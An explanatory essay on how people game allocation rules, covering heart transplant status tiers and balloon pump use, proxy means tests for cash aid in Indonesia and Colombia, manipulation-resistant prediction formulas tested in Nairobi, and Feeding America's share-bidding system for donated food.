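An American doctor can raise a heart patient's rank without falsifying anything. Until 2018, the United States sorted adult heart patients into three tiers. According to *Strategies for Expanding Donors Pool in Heart Transplantation*, the top tier included both patients on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs, and some stable patients with a long-term pump. On October 18, 2018, OPTN replaced the three tiers with six. The table uses figures for the new system's first five years from Martinez and Lindblad's *Five-Year Monitoring of Heart Allocation Proposal to Modify the Heart Allocation System* (2024).

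| Status | Typical patients | Share of new listings | Share of transplants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On ECMO, or with surgically implanted pumps for both sides of the heart | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | With a balloon pump or another temporary pump | 26% | 50% |
| 3 | On high-dose heart drugs with close monitoring, or with complications from a long-term pump | 11% | 16% |
| 4 | Stable with a long-term pump, or on heart drugs without close monitoring | 35% | 18% |
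| 5 | Also waiting for another organ | 3% | 1% |
| 6 | Everyone else | 19% | 5% |

A balloon pump is a catheter that inflates and deflates in the main artery to help the heart move blood. It adds only about half a liter of flow per minute, compared with up to 10 liters for ECMO, but it is cheap and easy to insert, according to *Special Considerations for Advanced Heart Failure Surgeries*.

The six tiers still apply in late 2026. The main change to status 2 took effect on September 10, 2025, when OPTN made it harder to qualify with a balloon pump or similar device.

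### Why a doctor might choose the pump

Suppose Rosa and Tom are equally ill, are both on heart drugs at status 3, and match the next available heart equally well. If Rosa's doctor inserts a balloon pump, Rosa moves to status 2 and gets the heart. Tom's doctor can respond by giving Tom a pump too. Their chances are then equal again, but both patients face the device's risks, such as bleeding and infection. If those risks are small compared with the value of a higher rank, each doctor helps their own patient by using the pump, whatever the other doctor does.

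Checking the records would reveal nothing wrong, because both patients do have pumps. Carmack (2023) recounts in *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* that people warned OPTN about this incentive in 2016, two years before the tiers took effect. In 2018 OPTN's ethics committee added that doctors could raise a patient's rank with more advanced treatment "even in the absence of true medical necessity".

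### What changed after October 2018

Parker, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers After the New Adult Heart Allocation*, compared 1,606 patients who joined the list between December 2017 and April 2018 with 1,567 who joined in the same months a year later. To compare the groups directly, they sorted the earlier patients into the new tiers. The share of patients listed with a balloon pump rose by 4 percentage points, and the share on low-dose heart drugs fell by 18 percentage points. The share in Status 2 was 14 percentage points higher than the share of earlier patients who would have been placed there.

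The shift occurred at most hospitals, not just a few aggressive ones. Ran, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Between-center variation in high-priority listing status under the new heart allocation policy*, studied about 4,500 patients in each period at 96 centers. Hospitals listed 25.5% of patients at status 1 or 2, compared with the 7% expected from earlier practice. After adjusting for patients' characteristics, Ran and colleagues found significant increases at 91 of the 96, ranging from about 5 to 50 percentage points.

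Balloon pump use increased much more over five years. In Martinez and Lindblad's data, 947 of 12,958 adult transplant recipients (7%) had a balloon pump before the change, compared with 4,507 of 16,915 (27%) afterwards. The number on ECMO rose from 116 to 1,046. Carmack reports that the share of patients with balloon pumps rose from 13% to nearly 40%, but those figures appear to be shares of the devices in use.

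Hospitals also asked for more exceptions, which let a patient hold a status without meeting its standard criteria. OPTN had hoped that more detailed tiers would reduce the need for them. In *The New Heart Allocation Policy Has Increased Listing by Exception*, Golbus, Ahn and colleagues (2022) compared two 20-month periods and found that transplants by exception instead rose from 204 of 3,133 (6.5%) to 1,210 of 3,790 (31.9%). The earlier count covers only the old top tier and the later one covers statuses 1 to 4, so the comparison overstates the rise somewhat.

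### Whether more patients survived

Patients with high-urgency listings now get hearts much sooner. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* compares patients in the old top tier with those in the new statuses 1 to 3, leaving out anyone on ECMO. The average wait fell from 71 days to 19, and deaths on the waiting list fell from 19% to 7%. Three-year survival after the transplant was almost the same, at 86% under the old system and 85% under the new one.

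The fall in waiting-list deaths is hard to interpret because the change also affected who counts as urgent. Suppose a tier holds 100 patients, 20 of whom would die waiting. If doctors use pumps to move another 100 patients into the tier, and only 5 of them would die waiting, the tier's death rate drops from 20% to 12.5% even though no one is safer.

At the same time, OPTN began sharing hearts over longer distances, and the proportion of hearts that stayed in the donor's local area fell from 66% to 24%. Medical care was also improving. Stanford researchers attributed a 38% fall in deaths among children waiting for hearts to better care rather than to changes in the allocation rules, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Policy changes fail to improve pediatric heart transplant survival* (2026).

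### How much of this was gaming

Carmack describes a 2023 study by Hanff and colleagues of 3,638 patients at status 2, 46% of whom qualified through a balloon pump. Those patients died less often while waiting than patients with surgically implanted devices, and their death rate was closer to that of patients at status 3. The death rates within status 2 should have been similar if doctors had used balloon pumps only for patients as ill as the others at that status.

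Some doctors reply that the low death rate among patients on the balloon pump shows how well the pump works. These patients might have died at a high rate without it, so the death rate alone can't show whether they needed it.

Patients with certain heart muscle diseases or congenital defects provide a better test. The devices that earn a high rank generally don't help them much, so a medical explanation for using those devices is harder to find. OPTN had created separate exceptions for this group. Yet according to *Impact of the new heart allocation policy*, most of these patients were listed at status 4 and had reached status 2 by the time of their transplant, apparently through balloon pumps instead of those exceptions.

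OPTN also looked at how many patients had tried drugs before getting a balloon pump. Of 2,206 registrations at status 2 with a balloon pump, 17% had an earlier status 3 form showing intensive drug treatment. In a different set of records, the share was 35%. Between 65% and 83% of registrations would therefore not have met a requirement to try drugs first. This range probably overstates how many patients skipped the drugs, because the status 2 form had no question about them.

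There are also good medical reasons to use the pump. Some patients develop dangerous heart rhythms on the drugs. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* explains that surgeons can insert a balloon pump through an artery near the shoulder, which lets the patient walk and exercise while waiting. The high rank also makes the pump a better treatment by shortening the wait. A temporary pump is a poor choice for a wait of 71 days but may be a sensible one for a week, and half of the status 2 patients in Hanff's study got a heart within six days.

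The shift was so fast and widespread that there is little doubt the tiers influenced treatment. The data can't show how many patients got a pump they didn't need, and a doctor who considers both a patient's condition and rank may not be able to say which one decided the treatment.

### Making the attribute harder to influence

OPTN considered moving all balloon pumps down to status 3. It decided against this because some patients really do need one urgently. The rule that took effect in September 2025 instead asks for evidence that drugs failed first. In the seven days before inserting the pump, the hospital must have tried one heart drug at a high dose or two at lower doses. Within one 24-hour period of that week, the patient must also have had all of the following:

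- systolic blood pressure below 90,
- a cardiac index, which measures blood flow relative to body size, below 2.0, and
- a wedge pressure, which shows how far blood is backing up behind the heart, above 15.

Emergencies such as a cardiac arrest have their own criteria, and patients who develop a dangerous heart rhythm on the drugs can move directly to the pump. For a patient to keep the status, the hospital must show every 14 days that the patient still can't manage without the pump.

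The same test applies to other temporary pumps that doctors insert through a blood vessel, because OPTN expected hospitals to switch to those pumps if they were exempt. Martinez and Lindblad's figures suggest that this concern was justified. In March 2021 OPTN issued guidance on what hospitals should submit when they request an exception for a patient on a temporary pump. The table shows how patients who received a heart at status 2 had qualified for that status.

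| Basis for status 2 | October 2018 to March 2021 | March 2021 to October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon pump, standard criteria | 41% | 28% |
| Other temporary pump through a blood vessel, standard criteria | 6% | 16% |
| Exception | 43% | 49% |

The share with a balloon pump fell, but the other two routes grew by more. Part of this may be due to better pumps, such as the Impella 5.5, that became available during these years.

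The new test still relies on the doctor. OPTN set no minimum time for the drug trial because it wanted to leave treatment decisions to physicians. A hospital could therefore meet the requirement with a brief attempt. Some patients may also have to spend time on drugs their doctors would have skipped. In OPTN's consultation, 53% of 251 responses supported the change and 12% opposed it. Transplant hospitals were the least enthusiastic group.

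An earlier reform suggests that stricter criteria can have a large effect. In October 2022 OPTN tightened the conditions under which patients could keep status 3 because of a blood clot in a long-term pump. Extension forms on this ground fell from 699 to 3 (OPTN, 2025). OPTN also lengthened each extension from 14 days to 90, but that alone would have reduced the number only to about 110. Newer pumps clot less often, which probably accounts for some of the remaining drop.

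Hospitals have less influence over a patient's priority when it depends on time rather than treatment. In June 2025 OPTN approved a rule that moves patients up to status 3 after six years on a long-term heart pump and to status 2 after eight, periods that no hospital can shorten (*Escalation of Status for Time on Left Ventricular Assist Device*, OPTN, 2025). OPTN planned to introduce the rule in September 2026. *Complications and Status Upgrades among Adult Heart Transplant Candidates with Durable LVADs* (2025) argues that six to eight years is too long to wait.

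### Review boards

According to OPTN's *Amend Status Extension Requirements in Adult Heart Allocation Policy*, a board of transplant professionals reviews each request for a heart exception, but only after the patient has received the higher status. Because waits at status 2 are now typically short, many patients may receive a new heart before the board reviews their case.

Before October 2018, boards reviewed requests from their own region. OPTN then assigned each region's requests to a board elsewhere to make the reviews more objective. Golbus and colleagues suggest that the new system may have inadvertently increased transplants by exception. One possible reason is that, under the old system, approving a request could deprive board members' own patients of a heart.

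A high number of exceptions doesn't prove that boards are too lenient. Golbus and colleagues found that after the change, patients with exceptions generally survived the first year after transplant about as often as others at the same status, though those with exceptions at status 4 did better. But survival after a transplant doesn't show how urgently someone needed it, which is what the tiers are supposed to measure.

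### Scores without steps

Tiers create large rewards at their boundaries. Rosa passes everyone at status 3 as soon as she has a pump. Under a continuous score, a small change in an attribute usually brings only a small gain. If Dana's creatinine rose from 1.2 to 1.3, her score would rise by about 0.7. OPTN uses a continuous score for lungs and has been working on one for hearts.

A continuous score doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate, and it can reward every small exaggeration, including ones that would not have moved a patient into a higher tier. A single yes-or-no fact can still add many points, as dialysis does in MELD. If a heart score gave many points for a balloon pump, it would recreate the problem of the tiers. To avoid this, it would have to rely more on measurements of how ill the patient is, and even those depend partly on when the doctor takes them and what treatment the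 patient is getting.

### Who can appeal

If a review board refuses an exception, OPTN's heart policy allows an appeal to the board and then to a committee. These procedures mainly serve hospitals, because the patient's transplant program submits the forms that determine a status, as OPTN's policy for status 1 specifies. A patient who thinks his rank is too low has to persuade his own doctors to request a higher one, or find another hospital that will.

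Tom is in a weaker position if his doctor declines to use a pump and Rosa gets the heart. He has no justified envy in the technical sense, because Rosa had the higher status and the hospital followed the rules. His complaint is that her status doesn't reflect greater need, but he will probably never learn who received the heart or why she had a pump.

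## Cash for poor households chosen by a formula

Governments of poorer countries find it hard to measure household income, because most people work informally and have no payslips or tax returns. Many therefore use a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from things officials can see, such as its roof, toilet and motorbike. Pakistan, Nigeria, Mexico, the Philippines and Indonesia are among those that do, according to *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020).

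### From a survey to a cut-off

A government builds the test in four steps:

1. It surveys a sample of households in detail, recording what each one consumes as well as its housing, possessions and members.
2. It runs a regression, which finds the weights on the visible facts that best predict consumption per person.
3. It sends enumerators from door to door to record the visible facts, and the formula converts each household's answers into predicted consumption.
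4. It pays the households below a cut-off, which can be a poverty line or the point at which the money runs out.

The formula usually has the form

ln(predicted consumption per person) = *a* + *b*₁*z*₁ + *b*₂*z*₂ + …,

where each *z* is a visible fact and each *b* is its weight. Because of the logarithm, each possession raises predicted consumption by a percentage.

Suppose a formula estimates the natural logarithm of what a family has to live on per person each month, in thousands of rupiah. The score starts at 5.6. It rises by 0.1 for brick walls, 0.1 for a private toilet, 0.2 for a motorbike and 0.3 for a refrigerator, and falls by 0.1 for each child. Wati's family has three children and everything on the list except a refrigerator. Its score is 5.7, or about 299,000 rupiah per person, so it qualifies if the cut-off is 320,000. Dewi's family is identical but owns a refrigerator, so its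 score is 6.0, or about 403,000, and it gets nothing. If Dewi's husband falls ill and the family has to live on 250,000 per person, its score stays the same because nothing the formula counts has changed.

Dewi's family would then be an error of exclusion, a poor household that the program leaves out. An error of inclusion is a household above the poverty line that gets the money. The mis-targeting rate is the share of all households in either group.

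Some programs don't use a regression. *Targeting accuracy and impact of a community-identified waiver card scheme* describes simpler tests that just count possessions or use weights chosen by experts.

### Formula or neighbors

Indonesia launched a national cash program in 2005 that paid about $10 a month to 19.2 million households. The World Bank estimated that 45% of the money went to households that weren't poor, and that 47% of poor households got nothing. Protests followed, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part.

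The government then worked with researchers on an experiment in 640 sub-villages, neighborhoods averaging 54 households each (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2010, *Targeting the Poor*). A fixed number of households in each sub-village, about 30% overall, received a single payment of 30,000 rupiah, about $3 or slightly more than a day's wage. A lottery determined which of three methods each sub-village used to choose the recipients.

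- Formula: Enumerators recorded 49 facts about every household, and the households with the lowest scores got the money.
- Neighbors' ranking: Residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest. A facilitator hung a string across the room, drew cards with the households' names in random order and asked where each one belonged on the string.
- Hybrid: Residents ranked everyone, and enumerators then visited the poorest households on the list, one and a half times as many as there were places. The formula made the final choice.

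The government fitted a separate formula for each district because the best signs of wealth varied so much. A private toilet raised predicted consumption by about 3% in Enrekang and about 20% in Pematang Siantar. On average, the formulas explained 48% of the variation in consumption.

Before the experiment, an independent company surveyed the consumption of about nine households in each sub-village. Alatas and colleagues used this survey to judge which households were actually poor, with a poverty line of about $2 a day. The table shows the main results.

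| | Formula | Neighbors' ranking | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households mis-targeted | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Complaints in the comment box, per sub-village | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Complaints to the sub-village head | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Heads who called the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Households that residents would add to the list | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Households that residents would remove | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
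| Cost per village, including residents' time | $153 | $110 | $213 |

The formula was more accurate by about 3 percentage points, a difference significant only at the 10% level. It left out 52% of poor households and paid 18% of those that weren't poor. Its advantage was limited because each sub-village had a fixed number of places. Unlike a ranking, a formula estimates how poor each household is, so the government could have used it to give poorer sub-villages more places. Alatas and colleagues calculate that this would have doubled the formula's advantage to about 6 points.

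Most of the neighbors' extra errors involved households close to the poverty line. A household somewhat above the line was 6.7 percentage points more likely to get the money when neighbors chose than when the formula was used, but the two methods were about equally good at identifying people who lived on less than $1 a day. The average consumption of households that got the money was also about the same under all three methods.

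Residents complained about 60% less where neighbors had done the ranking than where the formula was used. Facilitators also reported difficulties handing out the money in 13.5% of sub-villages that used the formula, compared with about 7% of those that used the ranking.

### Favoritism and fatigue

When neighbors decide who gets the money, local leaders might steer it to their friends and relatives. To test this, the researchers opened half of the meetings to everyone and limited the other half to at most seven people chosen by the sub-village head. About 48% of households attended the open meetings and 18% attended the restricted ones, but the mis-targeting rate was nearly the same in both.

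Leaders could still have dominated the open meetings, so Alatas and colleagues also checked who got the money. Leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to receive it under the neighbors' ranking than under the formula. This is good evidence against favoritism in these meetings, but the program paid only $3, once. Leaders may be more tempted by a program that pays every month, and Alatas and colleagues acknowledge that people might learn to manipulate the meetings over time.

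Fatigue seems to have been a bigger problem. The meetings took 1.7 hours on average, and ranking 75 households requires at least 363 comparisons. Because the cards were drawn in random order, the researchers could compare households considered early in the meeting with those considered late. The first household was about 6 percentage points less likely to be mistargeted than the last, although this estimate is imprecise. Early in the meeting, the neighbors did at least as well as the formula.

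### A different idea of poverty

Alatas and colleagues think the lists differed mainly because villagers don't define poverty as low consumption per person. If so, the mis-targeting rate favors the formula, which was built to predict consumption.

To check, they compared the lists with other measures of who was poor. The table shows how closely each list matched each measure, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

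| | Formula | Neighbors' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Residents' private rankings of one another | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| The sub-village head's private ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| How poor households considered themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Unsurprisingly, the meetings agreed with what residents had said privately. The last row is more informative because it uses people's self-assessments, and people know their own circumstances best. The neighbors' ranking matched those self-assessments better than the formula did.

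Villagers considered more than consumption when they ranked households. Among households with the same consumption per person, they ranked those headed by widows about 10 percentile points poorer. They ranked larger families as better off, presumably because people who live together share costs. They also ranked families connected to local leaders as better off, perhaps because those families have someone to turn to in a crisis.

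A lack of information doesn't seem to explain why villagers' rankings departed from consumption. Their private rankings still tracked consumption after Alatas and colleagues controlled for the formula's prediction, so villagers knew things that the formula missed. The good results early in the meetings also suggest that they knew enough to rank people by consumption.

### Do people just like taking part?

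Complaints may have dropped because residents had a different idea of poverty and got a list closer to the one they would have drawn up themselves. But they might also have been happier simply because they took part.

The small meetings make this second explanation unlikely, because far fewer households attended them, yet residents were just as satisfied as in places with open meetings. Another test counts against the first explanation. If people were happier because the neighbors' list was better than the formula's, satisfaction should have risen more where the two lists differed more, but Alatas and colleagues found no such pattern. They conclude in a footnote that what seems to matter is knowing that some local process took place.

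The hybrid complicates that conclusion because it also began with a local meeting, yet residents in the household survey, which covered only Central Java, were no more satisfied with it than with the formula alone. They did complain less. One explanation is that people want the local decision to be final and resent it when a formula overrules them. Another is that the hybrid's list was further from the residents' own view of who was poor.

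The idea that villagers define poverty differently is therefore a strong explanation for why the lists differed, but a weaker one for why people were happier. The experiment always changed the list and the procedure together, whereas laboratory studies of being heard can vary one without the other.

### Hiding the television

Households can make themselves look poorer by hiding possessions, such as a television, or by not buying them. Both make the formula less accurate, and not buying them also makes the family worse off.

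Banerjee and colleagues tested for both in Indonesia's 2015 poverty census, which covered 25 million households. Census workers asked about flat-screen televisions in randomly chosen provinces and about the number of rooms in the others. A second random draw determined whether they asked about phone SIM cards or modern toilets. The government had told every village that it would use the census to decide who got aid, but it kept the formula secret, so households had no way of knowing that the formula ignored the new questions.

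In March 2016, a separate national survey asked roughly 290,000 households what they owned. In provinces where the census had asked about flat-screen televisions, the share of households that reported owning one was 1.7 percentage points lower than in other provinces. Because 11% of all households reported owning one, this was a relative drop of about 15%. A year later the gap was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

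Banerjee and colleagues obtained data from retailers covering 85–90% of the market and found that sales didn't fall. If the drop in reported ownership were real, sales in those provinces would have had to fall by about 61%. At least 96% of the drop came from how people answered the survey.

The other three questions had no detectable effect. Enumerators usually walk through the house, so they can see the rooms and the toilet. A television is easy to hide, and people probably guessed that it mattered. Banerjee and colleagues calculate that if the formula had counted televisions, a household could have raised its chance of qualifying by about 12 percentage points by denying that it owned one, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items.

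The experiment suggests that this kind of test doesn't stop people from buying things, but it gives less reason for confidence in the test's accuracy. People hid their televisions in the 2016 survey even though it had nothing to do with aid. An earlier round of that survey supplied some of the data for the formulas in the 640 sub-villages. If wealthier families deny owning televisions in such a survey, the next formula will give televisions too little weight as a sign of wealth.

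### When officials know the formula

Governments almost always keep their formulas secret. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) summarizes a 2011 study by Camacho and Conover, which found that manipulation began to distort Colombia's poverty scores after local officials learned the formula. The amount involved was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover also mention anecdotes of people moving or hiding their possessions, and of families "borrowing and lending children."

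Knowing the formula makes this much easier. Dewi's family scores 6.0 and needs a score below about 5.77 to qualify. Anyone with the formula can see that the family could qualify by hiding the refrigerator, or by hiding the motorbike and borrowing one child. Without the formula, the family might hide a radio, which doesn't affect the score.

The contrast with Indonesia doesn't prove that secrecy made the difference. In Colombia, local officials knew the formula, and one official may be able to change many scores, while the television experiment looked only at what households did. The number of places may also matter. If each village has a fixed number, an official who lowers one family's score takes the money from another family there, who may object. Alatas and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number would prevent manipulation.

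A 2013 study by Niehaus and colleagues, which Björkegren and colleagues cite, found that asking about more poverty indicators can also make targeting worse when officials are corrupt, because eligibility becomes harder to verify.

If the formula is secret, though, Dewi can't tell whether the office turned her down because of the refrigerator or because someone entered the wrong number of children.

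### Scores that allow for manipulation

Björkegren and colleagues propose formulas that still work when everyone knows them. They estimate how hard it is for households to change each fact the formula uses and choose the weights accordingly.

Suppose a program pays *α* + *βx*, where *x* is something people can change, such as how many calls they make. A person who would naturally choose *n* can change it to *x* at a cost of ½*c*(*x* − *n*)². One more unit earns *β* and costs *c*(*x* − *n*), so the person stops at

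*x* = *n* + *β*/*c*,

which raises the payment by *β*²/*c*.

If *β* is 2 and *c* is 4 for everyone, each person adds half a unit and gets 1 more. The program can cancel this out by lowering *α* by 1, but people have still wasted effort. A more serious problem arises when some people find manipulation easier than others. If *c* is 1 for Achieng and 8 for Kamau, her payment rises by 4 and his by 0.5. The program then pays her 3.5 more than him just because she is better at gaming the formula.

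An ordinary regression chooses the weights that best fit people's natural behavior. The manipulation-resistant version instead minimizes the average of

[*y* − *α* − *β*(*n* + *β*/*c*)]²,

where *y* is the payment the program would ideally make. With several facts, it shifts weight away from those that are easy to change.

In a simulation designed to show how badly ordinary methods can fail, the regression had an average squared error of 0.27 before people reacted to it and 3,961 afterwards. The manipulation-resistant formula had an error of 9.2 if nobody reacted and 1.9 if people did. Refitting the formula each time people adapt to it, a common alternative, took about a thousand rounds to do nearly as well.

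Manipulation can also improve targeting if it is easiest for the people a program is meant to reach. The reasoning for making households apply in person is similar.

### A test in Nairobi

Some aid programs now use machine learning to estimate poverty from phone records, and people can change their phone use more easily than they can replace a roof. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* tested this approach for Togo's Novissi program, which had enough money for 29% of the people registered in eligible areas. The researchers simulated paying the 29% whom the model estimated to be poorest and compared them with the 29% who were actually poorest. But such a simulation can't show how people would change their phone use once aid depended on it.

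Björkegren and colleagues studied that question in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones but not what they said or wrote. In some weeks the app paid them to change one behavior, for example 3 shillings for every text they sent, and their responses showed how costly each behavior was to change. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) gives *c* as 0.03 cents for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. Ten extra texts therefore cost a participant the equivalent of 1.5 cents, ten extra outgoing calls 24 cents, and ten extra incoming calls about 55 cents.

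The app then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, roughly $10, if their phone use made them look like, for example, high earners or intelligent people. It calculated some payments with a standard formula and others with a manipulation-resistant one. Some participants saw the formula in plain words, with a calculator for trying out different behavior, while others saw neither.

Showing people the formula made the standard version perform 23% worse and the manipulation-resistant version 9.3% worse, according to the October 2025 draft of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight). The loss was therefore 59% smaller for the manipulation-resistant version, with a standard error of about 19 points. In an earlier draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), the losses were 17% and 6%. The exact size of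 the effect evidently depends on the analysis, but the manipulation-resistant version lost much less in both drafts.

The 2026 appendix also gives a predicted typical error for each payment when the app estimates people's income. The third formula in the table uses costs estimated by asking people hypothetical questions instead of paying them to change their behavior.

| | Secret formula | Disclosed formula |
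|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.57 | $3.88 |
| Manipulation-resistant | $3.58 | $3.59 |
| Manipulation-resistant, costs from a survey | $3.58 | $3.64 |

If these predictions are right, a government that used the manipulation-resistant formula would lose about a cent of accuracy per payment if the formula stayed secret, and gain 29 cents if it became public. The survey version provides most of that gain and would be much cheaper to produce. The choice of formula hardly mattered for guessing intelligence, where all the predicted errors were between $4.97 and $4.99.

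The experiment provides little evidence about whether phone records can identify poor people. In the 2020 analysis, a formula using three phone behaviors explained only about 2% of the variation in participants' income. An aid program would also reward people for looking poor, whereas the researchers mostly paid people to do more of something, though they penalized some behavior in the weeks when they were measuring how hard each behavior was to change. Making fewer calls may be harder or easier than making extra ones. People may also find better ways to manipulate the formula over several years than they did in a week, although the researchers had discussed with them beforehand how to change each behavior.

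If the method were applied to a census of possessions, it would probably put less weight on televisions, which are easy to hide, and more on toilets and rooms. But a family might then put off building a toilet in order to qualify. The Indonesian experiment found no sign of this, but the families in it didn't know the formula.

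## Donated food for American food banks

A cash program mainly has to work out who is poor, because households can spend the money on whatever they lack. A charity that gives away food also has to decide who gets which foods. Feeding America, a nonprofit that supplies about 200 regional food banks in the United States, used to rank the food banks by a poverty formula and offer newly arrived food to the one ranked first. In 2005 it kept the formula but let the food banks bid for the food they wanted. Economists have used the change to estimate how much is lost when food is allocated without asking food banks what they want.

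### A queue based on poverty

Most of the food comes from manufacturers and distributors that have more than they can sell. A typical donation is a truckload of 25,000 to 30,000 pounds. Food banks collect it and pass it on to local pantries and soup kitchens. Feeding America placed 200–220 million pounds a year this way from 2000 to 2004, according to *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017). Prendergast is an economist who helped design the system that replaced the queue.

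A food bank's place in the queue depended on its Goal Factor, a measure of need based on the population and poverty of its area. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2016) explains that Feeding America multiplied each food bank's share of national need by the total amount of food to get its "goal pounds". The food bank furthest below its goal got the next offer.

Suppose there are 200 million pounds to give out. A food bank with 1% of national need has a goal of 2 million pounds, and one with 0.5% has a goal of 1 million. If the larger one has received 1.86 million (93%) and the smaller one 935,000 (93.5%), the larger one gets the next call. If it takes a load of 30,000 pounds, it reaches 94.5%, so the smaller one is next.

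The food bank had four to six hours to accept or refuse the load, and it paid for its own transport. If it refused, Feeding America still counted the load as if the food bank had taken it, so the food bank lost its turn. The penalty was meant to keep donors happy, since companies stop offering food when their offers go unanswered.

The queue almost exactly met its goal of providing the same number of pounds for every client, since food banks with 1% more need received 1.01% more pounds. Food banks had little room for attribute manipulation, because they can't change how many poor people live in their areas. They generally regarded the system as transparent and fair. To avoid suspicion of favoritism, staff usually followed the ranking even when they expected a refusal, such as when they had to offer a Californian food bank tinned fruit from North Carolina.

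### Potatoes for Idaho

The Goal Factor measured how much food an area needed, but not which food. Food banks got about a quarter of their supplies from Feeding America, which knew little about what local donors had given them. It offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. Feeding America also treated all pounds alike, so a pound of potato chips used up as much of a food bank's goal as a pound of peanut butter.

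Fresh produce was an exception, since a food bank could refuse it without losing its turn. It spoils quickly, so Feeding America usually offered it first to the food bank nearest the donor, which may be why it kept offering potatoes to Idaho's food bank.

*How to actually feed America* (Sutton, 2025) recounts that Susannah Morgan, who ran the Food Bank of Alaska, once had to choose between paying $5,000 to ship a truckload of pickles in five-gallon buckets and losing her place in line. Another time, after months of asking for frozen chicken, she learned that Feeding America had found her some in Alabama.

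A food bank's refusal showed something about what it valued, so the queue wasn't a purely attribute-based rule. But the penalty discouraged refusals, and Feeding America couldn't tell from a refusal of pickles that the food bank in Alaska wanted chicken.

Prendergast calculates that Feeding America could have improved the queue slightly by sending food banks with high Goal Factors smaller amounts of better food, but that this would have helped far less than letting food banks choose.

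### Bidding with shares

The new method, the Choice System, started on July 1, 2005. Feeding America gave each food bank a budget of an invented currency, called shares, in proportion to its Goal Factor. Twice each weekday, food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads, and the highest bidder for each load wins it and pays its bid. At midnight, Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day, also in proportion to Goal Factor. If food banks spend 10,000 shares in a day, one with 2% of the total Goal Factor receives 200 of them, whether or not it bought anything.

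How much each food bank can spend therefore still depends on an attribute of that food bank, but it chooses what to buy based on its own values. Feeding America had considered charging real money but feared that food banks in wealthy areas, or with good fundraisers, would outbid the rest.

Several food bank directors distrusted markets of any kind. John Arnold, a member of the design committee who later became one of the system's keenest users, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." The committee added protections for small food banks, many of which have only a few staff. Sealed bids prevent larger food banks from outbidding them at the last minute. Food banks with below-median Goal Factors can borrow shares without interest, and several food banks can bid together for one truckload.

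Food banks can also make negative bids, down to −2,000 shares. The winner then earns shares for taking a donation that nobody wants, such as pickles. This keeps donors happy without forcing any food bank to take the donation.

Asking for bids meant giving up strategy-proofness, because a food bank willing to pay 5,000 shares should bid less if it expects nobody else to bid above 3,000. Prendergast argued for a second-price auction, in which the winner pays only the runner-up's bid and so has less reason to bid low. The other members preferred to have winners pay what they bid because that rule was clearer.

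### What the bids showed

Food banks valued some foods far more than others. Between 2005 and 2011, one pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of produce. According to Sutton, the economists had expected cereal to cost about six times as much as broccoli. Produce was so cheap because local donors already supplied plenty of it, and a food bank with a warehouse full of food has little use for more potatoes, however nutritious they are.

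Prendergast divided the foods into cheap and expensive ones. He called food banks "food-rich" if they bought more of the expensive foods than average and "food-poor" if they bought less. The table shows how many million pounds of food an average food bank would buy in a year if both groups spent their whole budgets.

| | Cheap food | Expensive food |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mix, as under the queue | 1.91 | 0.57 |
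| Food-rich | 1.15 | 0.69 |
| Food-poor | 2.30 | 0.51 |

Food-rich and food-poor banks differ partly because Prendergast sorted them by what they bought. But he didn't sort them by how much they spent, and food-rich banks left more of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else. Food-poor banks ended up with 66% more cheap food and 10% more expensive food than an equal mix would have given them, while food-rich banks got less of both.

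Under the new system, a quarter of food banks took less than half as many pounds as the queue would have given them, and another quarter took twice as many. In Prendergast's 2016 draft, a food bank with 10% more need got only 4.3% more pounds. By the queue's standard of equal pounds per client, the new system is much less fair. The larger food banks, which usually have more local donors, were choosing better food or saving their shares instead of taking more pounds.

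Much of the variation in what food banks bought was temporary. When Prendergast regrouped the food banks every two months by their recent purchases, the food-poor group bought 94% more cheap food than the equal mix, up from 20% more in the long-run comparison. Even a formula that accurately reflected every food bank's permanent preferences would miss these short-term changes.

Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, estimates that the change raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year, and saved another $16 million because food banks collected from closer donors. An earlier estimate of $70 million, in Chicago Booth's *Market Forces Can Help Fill Food Banks*, converted shares into dollars by comparing bids for similar loads at different distances. Each extra mile of driving costs about 80 cents, so the drop in a food bank's bid for a more distant load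 shows roughly how many dollars a share is worth to it.

### More food and an idle committee

The supply of food rose by more than 50 million pounds in the first year and by over 100 million in all. Food banks provided about 12 million pounds a year by selling their surplus for shares. Most of the rest came from donors, who no longer had to wait while Feeding America telephoned one food bank after another. Food had sometimes sat on a loading dock for three days, but now it usually left within 12 hours.

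The timing suggests that the new system caused much of the increase, but there was no comparison group. Hurricane Katrina struck two months after the launch and may also have prompted donations.

Feeding America had set up a Fairness and Equity Committee of three food bank directors to hear appeals from food banks whose needs the Goal Factor missed. By 2017 nobody had asked for a hearing, so the committee had never met. Food banks could also have Feeding America's staff bid for them, but almost never did. Prendergast takes this as strong evidence that the system doesn't disadvantage small food banks.

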